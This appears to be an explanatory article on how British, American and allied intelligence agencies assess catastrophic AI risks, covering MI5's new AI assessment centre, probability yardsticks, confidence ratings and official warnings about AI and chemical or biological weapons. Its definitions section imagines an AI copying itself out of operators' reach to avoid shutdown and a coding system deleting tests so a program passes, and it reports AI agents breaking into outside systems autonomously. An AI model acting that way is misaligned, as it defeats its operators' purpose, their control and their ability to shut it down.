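# How intelligence agencies assess catastrophic risks from AI: chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control

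## Who assesses AI risk for governments, and what is an intelligence assessment?

Intelligence and security agencies warn governments about threats, and in recent years some have begun to publish judgements about artificial intelligence (AI). Two of the risks they discuss would be catastrophic: AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and people could lose control of AI systems. An intelligence assessment is a government agency's reasoned judgement about a threat, based on secret and open information and written for decision-makers. On 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, announced that it had set up a centre to write such assessments about AI.

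### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

MI5 launched the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) earlier in 2026 and houses it at its London headquarters, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. McCallum said in a speech that the centre would produce "all-source assessments" and "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). All-source assessments draw on every kind of information an agency can get, secret and public.

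*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) names three bodies that lend experts to the centre. The AI Security Institute is a government research organisation, founded in 2023, that studies and tests advanced AI models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses threats to computer systems. The National Crime Agency investigates serious and organised crime. MI5 adds its own casework on terrorists and hostile states. None of the four could easily judge alone whether a terrorist group is likely to get dangerous help from a new model, because mostly different people know what the model can do and what the group is trying to do.

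Constantin reports that McCallum said the centre would give government "a single version of the truth". El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic-language report based on Politico Europe's coverage, gives a fuller account of what he said. The centre will study emerging trends and work out how Britain can best understand and rank the various AI threats. MI5 created it partly to stop departments from confusing everyone with conflicting assessments. This aim seems sensible, but departments that rely on one assessment will also share its mistakes.

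MI5 already had two centres of this kind, one for terrorism and one for state threats. According to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, representatives of 16 departments and agencies staff the terrorism centre. Its head answers to the director general of MI5, who reports on its work to the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior committee that oversees assessment for the prime minister and cabinet. A board under the Cabinet Office monitors whether departments get the analysis they need. JTAC also sets the UK's terrorism threat level, as described in MI5's *Terrorism threat levels*.

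AITAC will describe threats, but the government will make the final decisions on how to respond, McCallum explained, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. There are two good reasons for this separation. First, ministers answer to Parliament and analysts do not, which matters because a response costs money, may restrict what people and companies can do, and often needs new law. Second, analysts who had to defend a policy would have a motive to skew the assessment behind it. MI5 also keeps ministers out of its assessments. In *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced*, the service stated that it takes the decision on the level "independently of Ministers".

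On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain". Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Burnham told a committee of MPs the next day that he would seek a global "compact" on AI during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, with guardrails including prompt reporting of incidents and access for independent monitors. One could share the concern in the institute's advice and still disagree with Burnham's decision to seek a compact.

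People also argue over how to respond to a threat without disputing the intelligence about it. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, promises to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that his plans contain no new regulatory power and no timetable.

### Misuse, loss of control and three related terms

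LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes McCallum distinguishing "misuse of AI by human adversaries" from "the potential risks posed by AI itself". Most official writing on the subject makes a similar distinction.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a hostile purpose. For example, MI5 says it has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance. McCallum is most worried about misuse involving biological weapons, a threat he described as not yet realised.

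Officials use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials. Sarin, the nerve agent that a Japanese sect released on the Tokyo underground in 1995, is a chemical weapon.

Uplift is how much AI adds to what a person or group could do with other available means. A chatbot provides almost no uplift if it gives someone a fact, even an alarming one, that they would have found in a textbook in ten minutes. If a novice completes a laboratory procedure with the chatbot's guidance, and similar novices with books and a search engine fail, the uplift is large. Uplift is hard to measure because someone has to find out what would have happened without the AI.

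Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, an AI system might copy itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keep running there after they try to shut it down. If a system breaks a rule but stops when an engineer shuts it down, people are still in control.

Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. For example, if a user asks a coding system to make a program pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, it has followed the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. Poor alignment is one possible cause of loss of control, though a badly aligned system with little capability and no access to anything important would mostly cause minor problems.

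### From collection to a published judgement

An intelligence assessment begins with collecting information. In the UK, MI5 runs investigations and informants at home, MI6 recruits sources abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. Staff add research papers, company documents and news. Analysts then judge how reliable each source is, compare the sources, and write a judgement, which colleagues challenge before it goes to ministers and officials. The foreword to CETaS (2024), a report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, warns of "drowning in data" and failing to spot emerging risks. It recommends AI tools as part of the solution, but says analysts must question them for bias and robustness as they would any human source.

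The public sees only some of the result. MI5's *Threats and Advice* explains that most of the service's work is secret, but that it shares information where people need to know about a threat and what they can do about it. Officials leave out anything that might expose a source or a method, so readers can check the wording and logic of a published judgement but usually not the evidence.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is a good example of an intelligence assessment, although it covers cyber intrusion rather than either of the two catastrophic risks. It draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. It gives the key judgements first and the reasoning after, and it uses the probability yardstick, an official table that assigns probability ranges to words such as "unlikely". It also states that it excludes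 influence operations and that its time horizon, the period its judgements cover, ends in 2027. The previous edition, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, included a comment on government policy under a separate heading from the assessment.

The period an assessment covers matters a good deal with AI. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. By October 2026 AI agents had broken into outside systems autonomously in several incidents. In one of them, ITPro reports, OpenAI's models got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is debatable whether this was an "advanced" attack from end to end, and even if it was, an unlikely event doesn't prove the judgement was wrong. Still,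 the judgement looks shakier than it did when it was published, and the NCSC had warned in the same document that technical surprise was likely. After his speech, McCallum acknowledged that the MI5 teams studying how Britain's adversaries may act over the next five years now find those timescales shrinking because of AI, according to El Balad.

Agencies from different countries sometimes publish together. On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned in a joint statement that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk over the following months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes the joint statement as rare.

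### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts commonly break a threat into three parts. Capability is what an adversary is able to do, intent is what the adversary wants to do, and opportunity is whether circumstances offer an opening. People often write the formula as a multiplication:

threat = capability × intent × opportunity

The multiplication signs mean that there is no threat if any one of the three is absent, however large the other two are. The formula can be used without numbers. Published British practice uses a slightly different list. MI5 refers to capability, intent and timescale when it explains a terrorism threat level, and ProtectUK, a police website on counter-terrorism, adds the available intelligence. Timescale covers how soon an attack might come, which "opportunity" leaves rather vague.

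The formula works well for misuse. In extracts published by LBC, McCallum said that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for some 25 years but have not found them easy to get. So they had the intent but mostly lacked the capability. AI could increase that capability, which is why uplift gets so much attention. It could also create opportunity if the safeguards on a widely available model fail.

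The formula does not fit loss of control well, because it was designed for human adversaries. Capability still applies, since one can test what a system is able to do. Opportunity also applies, as the access that people give a system to networks, money or other software. Intent is harder to apply, because a system could do great damage in pursuit of a goal that nobody would call hostile. In a speech a year earlier, McCallum spoke of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and allowed that AI "may never 'mean' to cause us harm", as The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reports. The question about intent then becomes one about alignment, which an agency cannot settle with an informant or an intercepted phone call. It needs people who can examine the model, which is presumably one reason why the AI Security Institute contributes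 to AITAC.

### The American bodies

The United States divides the same work among more institutions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates US intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces ODNI's creation to the reforms that followed the commission's July 2004 report, which found serious failures in how agencies shared information. Each year ODNI publishes an Annual Threat Assessment on behalf of all the agencies. It released the latest on 18 March 2026, with testimony to the Senate (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

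Within ODNI, senior analysts on the National Intelligence Council write longer studies, including National Intelligence Estimates, which are the American agencies' most formal collective judgements. An agency that disagrees with an estimate can have its dissent recorded in the text, which gives readers some idea of how firm the agreement is. This way of handling conflicting views differs from McCallum's single version of the truth.

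The Department of Homeland Security deals with threats inside the country, including CBRN threats. Its intelligence office passes warnings to state and local authorities and to the companies that run essential services.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is the closest American counterpart to the AI Security Institute. It took the name CAISSI in 2026, the year an executive order led the US government to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its documents. It is not an intelligence agency, and some observers doubt its independence.

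Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that these bodies do not produce a shared view. Her evidence is a dispute over Mythos 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) made by Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and a safeguarded version of it. The company disputed the grounds and restored access after an agreement at the end of the month. In Hersman's account, government and industry had no shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went. She proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where officials and companies would exchange what they know. AITAC, as McCallum described it, pools the knowledge of public bodies. Hersman's centre would also include the developers, who know their models best and have a commercial interest in what the assessments conclude.

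### Five kinds of document

A headline about a spy agency's warning on AI may rest on any of several sorts of text, and they support quite different conclusions.

An intelligence assessment, such as the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, considers both what adversaries can do and what they want to do, and states how likely an outcome is. A technical test of a model is much narrower, in that testers give the model tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. Hersman cites a benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not weaponisation. It also doesn't show who might use such a model or whether they could make anything with its answers. Analysts may use test results in an assessment as one piece of evidence on capability.

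Governments compile risk registers to plan for emergencies. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, covers floods, pandemics and attacks, and grades each by likelihood and impact. Its entries describe a reasonable worst case rather than a forecast, because planners need to know what they might have to cope with.

An advisory board's report gives the opinion of experts, often from outside government, at officials' request. The experts may not have seen any secret material, and they usually recommend a course of action, which intelligence analysts try not to do. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was also advice, though it came from a body inside government.

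A speech by an agency's director is the least rigorous of these texts and the one newspapers quote most. The speaker chooses the emphasis and may mix judgement with policy. In her Senate testimony of March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy and credited his policies with several successes. She also told senators that it would be critical for humans to remain in control of AI. That is a view about what should happen and includes no estimate of whether it will.

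Some speeches pass on a formal judgement. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture in which the head of the NCSC relayed his organisation's assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure. "Likely" is a term from the yardstick and stands for a range of probability. McCallum was ranking his concerns when he called bioweapons the misuse case to which he would "attach greatest weight", and that phrase does not correspond to any percentage.

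## What do agencies mean by "unlikely" or "a remote chance"?

Official definitions of such words go back to a misunderstanding in 1951. In March, the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate which concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates and later ran it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had read the phrase to mean something much less likely.

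Kent then asked the other board members the same question. They had all approved the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Vague wording makes it easy for people to approve the same phrase when their estimates differ.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart. They began by attaching odds to eleven expressions, but gave up because their information could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five grades, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Kent warned readers that by "unlikely" he meant about a one in four chance. He also saw that a writer who calls a 30% chance of something important "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than he intends. Analysts today would still be correct to call a 30% chance that a terrorist group gets a chemical weapon "unlikely",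 though a chance that high would alarm ministers.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued, and he conceded, that many readers take words loosely however carefully the writer has chosen them. Kent dropped the idea of an official vocabulary, but the agencies adopted one decades later.

### The American and British yardsticks

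American analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI has since amended. British analysts use the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for their profession. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version of the yardstick.

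| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
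| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

In both tables, "unlikely" covers chances that most people would take seriously. When the NCSC called fully automated advanced cyber attacks unlikely in the period to 2027, it meant they had roughly a one in four to one in three chance of happening. If an agency makes ten such judgements and its odds are right, it should expect about three of the ten events to occur.

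The American and British tables differ in ways that could mislead someone who reads both. An American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". The British table also has gaps between its ranges and no term for an even chance. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) has a third scale, printed in its 2026 report *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, on which "highly unlikely" means 1–10%. On the British table, the same term means about 10–20%. It would help if joint Five Eyes statements named the table they use.

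The UK government says it uses words rather than numbers because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. That concern is fair, but a range such as 50–60% would address most of it.

### One in twenty and one in a million

Both tables are least precise at the low end, which makes them less useful for describing catastrophic risks. The British "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, so it includes both a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in a million chance, although the first is 50,000 times as large. The American table stops at 1%, so it doesn't cover a 1 in a million event. An analyst would presumably still call such an event "remote", since the table has no lower term.

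Suppose that an event has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance that it happens at least once in twenty years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With an annual chance of 1 in a million, the same calculation gives about 0.002%. An official who reads "remote chance" cannot tell which of these figures to plan for, and the difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

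The British government uses much finer numbers in its National Security Risk Assessment, the internal counterpart of the National Risk Register. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk should generally have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year to be included. The top of the "remote chance" band is 5,000 times higher. Planners also include an attack without such a figure if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. Presumably this is because nobody can calculate a 1 in 100,000 chance for a terrorist plot.

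Analysts can be more exact than the yardstick. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) allows other probabilistic language if the writer explains what it means, so an assessment could refer to "a remote chance, which we put below 1 in 1,000". But there is so little evidence about an event that has never happened that few analysts could defend 1 in 1,000 against a colleague who preferred 1 in 100,000. Both governments sensibly tell analysts to take particular care over competing hypotheses when an improbable event would have severe results, but this doesn't produce a numerical estimate.

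### Analytic confidence

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, so agencies separately rate their analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis of a judgement is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility must lower confidence in most judgements about AI, even when the sources are excellent.

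Suppose two teams of analysts are estimating the chance that a certain kind of extremist group will try to make a chemical weapon. The first team has records of 100 similar groups, 30 of which tried, and the second has records of only ten, three of which tried. Both teams put the chance at 30% and call it "unlikely". Then reports arrive of five more groups, all of which tried. The first team's estimate rises to 33% (35 of 105), which it can still call "unlikely", but the second team's rises to 53% (8 of 15), so it has to withdraw the word.

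The two teams can use confidence ratings to show how much their estimates might change. The team with 100 records could write "unlikely, high confidence", meaning that it has good grounds for the 30% and doesn't expect to revise it much. The team with ten records should write "unlikely, low confidence", because it has the same best estimate but the next piece of news could change it a lot, in either direction. Real analysts seldom have such tidy counts, and they would also want to know whether the five new groups were typical.

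Low confidence does not mean that the event is less likely or that the judgement is probably wrong, though people often read it that way. A minister who hears "unlikely, low confidence" should ask what information would settle the matter and whether there is time to get it, while one who hears "unlikely, high confidence" has little to gain from asking for more intelligence before deciding. British analysts are supposed to help by stating where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

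American rules on confidence grew partly out of the Iraq war. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence language without explaining it, according to a short history by the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviews of whether analysts express uncertainty properly, and the 2007 version of the directive put this into practice. The current version forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean either that an attack is probable but the evidence is thin, or that the writer doubts an attack will come.

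A confidence rating is most useful when it applies to one judgement. In its 2026 report, NZSIS states "medium confidence" in its assessments overall, which cover espionage, foreign interference, insider threats and violent extremism. The service can hardly know all four subjects equally well, so a reader interested in one of them learns little from the rating.

### "We have no evidence that" and "not yet realised"

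The UK government expects an analytical judgement to contain a hypothesis, a probability expressed in words and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. Two phrases that officials often use about new threats don't meet this standard.

"We have no evidence that a group is building a weapon" describes what an agency has found. How much comfort to take from it depends on how likely the agency was to find something if it was there. Say that analysts start with a 20% chance that the group has a weapons programme, and that the agency's sources would detect a real programme 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the sources report nothing, the chance of a programme falls to

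(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the same sources would detect a programme only 10% of the time, finding no evidence lowers the chance only to about 18%. The agency would publish the same sentence in both cases. An agency that wants to reassure people honestly should also say how hard it looked and whether it would expect to find evidence if a programme existed. In Kent's Cold War example, analysts wrote that the Soviets "could develop" a radar though there was no evidence that they were doing so. Readers learned about a capability and the limits of the reporting, but not how likely the radar was.

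McCallum's description of the threat from AI-assisted biological weapons as "not yet realised" has a different fault, which is that it describes the past and gives no forecast or period for one to cover. If nobody has carried out the threat by October 2026, the phrase is accurate whether the chance of someone doing so in the following year is remote or almost certain. Newspapers can easily turn it into reassurance (it hasn't happened) or alarm (it hasn't happened yet), though the words support neither reading.

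"Could", "may" and "might" belong in the same group. The British guidance criticises sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is. The AI Security Institute's warning to Burnham that AI could outpace human control gave no odds either.

Kent did want analysts to keep the word "possible", but only for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds no one could estimate. They were to use it without a modifier, never as "serious possibility" or "just possible". This seems a good rule for some questions about AI. It is better for an agency to admit that it can't estimate a likelihood than to pick a probability band anyway. Kent also noted that if analysts call too many things possible, readers will pay less attention to the ones that matter.

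### New Zealand's LOW and other misleading labels

Many people see official probabilities only in the form of terrorism threat levels, whose labels can be more misleading than the words in an assessment. New Zealand's level was LOW from November 2022. NZSIS's *Terrorist attack in New Zealand remains a realistic possibility* explains that LOW meant an attack was a "realistic possibility", or 25–50% likely. Few people who saw the word LOW can have guessed that it included probabilities as high as 50%. The British yardstick uses "realistic possibility" for about 40% to just under 50%, so even an intelligence officer from an allied country could have misread New Zealand's use of the phrase.

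In January 2026, New Zealand renamed its LOW threat level POSSIBLE and changed the level below it from VERY LOW to UNLIKELY. NZSIS's *National Terrorism Threat Level unchanged but described as POSSIBLE under updated language* explains that the service wanted the public to find the levels more meaningful, and that some communities had felt the old definitions did not reflect the threats they faced. POSSIBLE is less reassuring than LOW, but its definition is only that officials assess an attack as possible, and in ordinary English an unlikely event is also possible. Readers still need the percentages, which the published definitions of the levels do not include.

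Australia's terrorism threat level in June 2026 was "probable", but Mike Burgess, the head of its domestic security service, said this "does not tell the full story". According to The Straits Times' *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns*, he explained that politically motivated violence was becoming more likely than the word suggested. But the next level up, "expected", applies only when the service has intelligence about a specific attack, and it had none. The top of the Australian scale therefore depends partly on what the service knows, and a rising likelihood may not be enough to move the level.

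Norway's scale separates likelihood from threat level more openly. MojaNorwegia's *Norwegian security services* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's security service raised the likelihood of an attempted attack within a year from "possible" to "probable" but left the threat level at 3 out of 5. The two judgements are consistent because the Norwegian levels depend on how far plotters have got with their plans. Someone who followed only the threat level would have missed the change in likelihood. If a government ever publishes a threat level for AI, it will have to decide which of these quantities the level should measure.

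### How people read the words, and how well analysts forecast

Researchers have tested whether official definitions work. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early survey published as a companion to Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

The largest experiment comes from climate science, where the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) also uses a table of probability words. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some people saw only the words, while others also saw the numerical range printed beside them. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took unlikely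 things to be more likely than the scientists meant. Printing the range brought their answers closer to the official meaning. The subjects were members of the public reading about the climate, and ministers reading about weapons may do better, but adding the range takes little effort.

Inside government, analysts often rely on what other agencies have written, and Dhami (2018) points out that errors in communicating uncertainty can compound as reports pass between agencies. A centre such as AITAC, which combines the work of several bodies, is exposed to this problem. In *Words or Numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) review the psychological research and conclude that agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers misunderstand them, but argue that training can reduce these problems, whereas words will remain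 vague.

One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, claims that American analysts rarely consult the official table, because it is cumbersome and much of the best work happens in quick emails and phone calls. He recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and thinks the customer would have been content with "likely".

Such distinctions are useful only if analysts can make them accurately. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit with what happened. They measured discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separated events that occurred from those that did not, and calibration, which is whether, for example, events given a 75% chance occurred about 75% of the time. The analysts did very well on both. Their main fault was underconfidence,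 as many of their probabilities could have been closer to 0% or 100%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to coarser scales, including scales like the one in the American directive. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This counts against the view that a word like "likely" is precise enough, at least for forecasters who, like those in the tournament, have practised giving numbers and receive regular feedback.

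None of this research can show that anyone is good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose all 1,514 Canadian forecasts had concerned rare disasters and none of the disasters had happened. By a standard statistical rule, this would only have ruled out an average chance above about 1 in 500 (3 divided by 1,514), with 95% confidence. The result would have been consistent with estimates of both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The tournament had far more forecasts, but many people were answering the same few hundred questions, so there were far fewer separate outcomes to check the forecasts against.

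The usual scoring method, the Brier score, also does little to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 5% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a forecast of 1 in a million scores almost exactly zero. That difference is tiny compared with the penalties for ordinary mistakes on ordinary questions, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 50,000 about every catastrophe on the list and still rank near the top.

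## What have agencies said about AI and chemical or biological weapons?

British and American officials have warned publicly since at least 2023 that AI might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They have mostly used "could" and "may", which have no probability range on either country's yardstick. Some warnings concern terrorists with little training, while others concern governments that already have weapons programmes. An AI system that helps one of these groups may not help the other much.

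### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

The UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* in October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it was highly unusual for the government to publish its analysis of such risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

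The government judged that violent non-state actors could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about attacks, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It said they would still face obstacles in getting components and manufacturing equipment, and in gaining tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice rather than instructions. These obstacles had been shrinking, and the government thought AI could speed this up.

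The government gave no probability that anyone would get a chemical or biological weapon. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated people carry out attacks that had been beyond them, but that judgment covered attacks of every kind, not chemical or biological attacks specifically. The government expected digital harms such as fraud and cyber attacks to be both the most likely and the most damaging in the period to 2025. It also thought AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones.

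That period is now over, and in October 2026 McCallum still described the biological threat as not yet realised. So the government seems to have been right to put digital harms first. This is little evidence of whether it was also right that the obstacles to making weapons were shrinking, because they could shrink a great deal before anyone overcame them all.

American officials were less united. The International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US secretary of state, reported in November 2023 that it had found no consensus within the US government on the danger. Its finding doesn't show which officials were right. Later American documents present a single view, but the officials who approved them may still have disagreed. Kent discovered in 1951 that people can approve the same sentence while holding very different estimates.

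President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DHS completed the report in April 2024 and published it that June. DHS's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote it as a policy report, with recommendations. DHS's intelligence office publishes a separate Homeland Threat Assessment each year, and released the 2025 edition in October 2024.

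In the CBRN report, DHS warned that AI could lower the barriers for people at every level of skill, a wider group than the British government had described. DHS also thought that known gaps in existing American rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether deliberate or accidental.

One official has described any such weapon threat as low probability but high impact, which is a reasonable summary of how many officials talk about the subject. "Low probability" is not a term on either yardstick and could cover a very wide range. "High impact" could describe a chemical attack that kills a dozen people or an epidemic that kills millions.

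### The US assessment of March 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a higher formal status than any of these. Congress requires it by law, and the National Intelligence Council prepared it with all the US agencies. It focuses on threats in the following year and uses information available up to 14 March 2026.

The section on weapons of mass destruction in ODNI (2026) is about governments and does not mention AI. It often combines chemical and biological weapons under one abbreviation, CBW. For example, ODNI judges that China "probably possesses" CBW capabilities that threaten American and allied forces and civilians. Readers cannot tell whether this judgement is about chemical weapons, biological weapons or both.

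Where the section treats chemical and biological weapons separately, the chemical threat is much better documented. Russian intelligence services have used Novichok, a type of nerve agent, in two assassination attempts since 2018, and Russia's military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. North Korea keeps chemical weapons and may use them in a war or a covert attack. Iran was breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, before the US-led military campaign against it began in February 2026.

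ODNI reports no recent use of biological weapons. It judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably maintain the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. North Korea is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. Before the campaign, Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes.

ODNI uses "probably" (a 55–80% chance) for most of its judgements about these programmes, and the agencies think it more likely than not that three states can make traditional biological weapons. For new technology, ODNI uses "could" and gives no odds. It says advances in dual-use biotechnology, meaning research that has both peaceful and military uses, "could lead to novel biological threats" or raise the potential for an accidental release of pathogens.

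ODNI lists bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data, among the fields of dual-use biotechnology. Researchers in that field now rely heavily on AI, so ODNI may have had AI partly in mind. But it didn't say so, and it would be wrong to cite the sentence as a finding about AI.

ODNI also admits that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to detect weapons programmes and follow their progress. A lack of evidence of a weapons programme is therefore not very reassuring if the programme could pass for ordinary pharmaceutical research.

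The assessment's separate section on AI does not mention chemical or biological weapons. ODNI writes there that AI could aid "weapons and systems design", but the phrase most naturally refers to conventional arms, because the same sentence goes on to cover cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, and the previous one is about targeting in recent wars. A news report that American intelligence agencies think AI may help design weapons would be accurate, but it would mislead many readers about which weapons the agencies meant.

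The agencies do not link AI to these weapons, possibly because their assessment looks only one year ahead and they expect AI to matter later. They may also have a view that they keep secret, as the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers further information in a classified setting. Another possible reason is that they had other priorities. The foreword cautions against "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us", and ODNI's list of top concerns for the US homeland includes terrorism and weapons of mass destruction but not AI. None of these explanations amounts to a judgement that the risk is low. The agencies could have stated briefly that the chance was remote if they had studied the question and reached that conclusion.

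Klippenstein (2026), a journalist who covers the American intelligence agencies, argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* that they see AI as simply magnifying existing threats. He contrasts this with public talk of human extinction, but concedes that the agencies are prone to exaggerating threats. His account resembles what the British government wrote in 2023, but it is his own interpretation, and ODNI does not state it in either the weapons section or the AI section. His interpretation is more reassuring than talk of extinction, but only somewhat, because terrorists who want biological weapons and cannot make them are an existing threat, and AI would magnify it by helping them succeed.

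The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US military, also concentrates on states. In a written statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Lieutenant General Adams named AI and biotechnology among the technologies changing the threats to the United States as its adversaries modernise their forces. Listing the two together is a much weaker claim than saying that one makes the other more dangerous.

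### Why AI might matter less to states than to terrorists

ODNI's account of state programmes helps to explain why so many warnings about AI concern terrorists rather than states. The governments it describes already have much of the capability for an attack and are held back mainly by their limited intent. According to ODNI, most states with these programmes developed the weapons for limited purposes such as targeted killings and special operations, although some have recently pursued larger stocks for the battlefield. Russia will probably continue to respect the longstanding norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its conflict with Ukraine changes significantly.

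AI that explains known techniques would add little for a state that has employed specialists for years. It might add more if it helped those specialists develop something new, or helped a government without a programme to start one. ODNI expects that some countries without weapons of mass destruction may seek them because of regional insecurity, doubts about alliances, and less fear of punishment. These reasons are political, so AI could make such a decision easier to carry out but would be unlikely to cause it.

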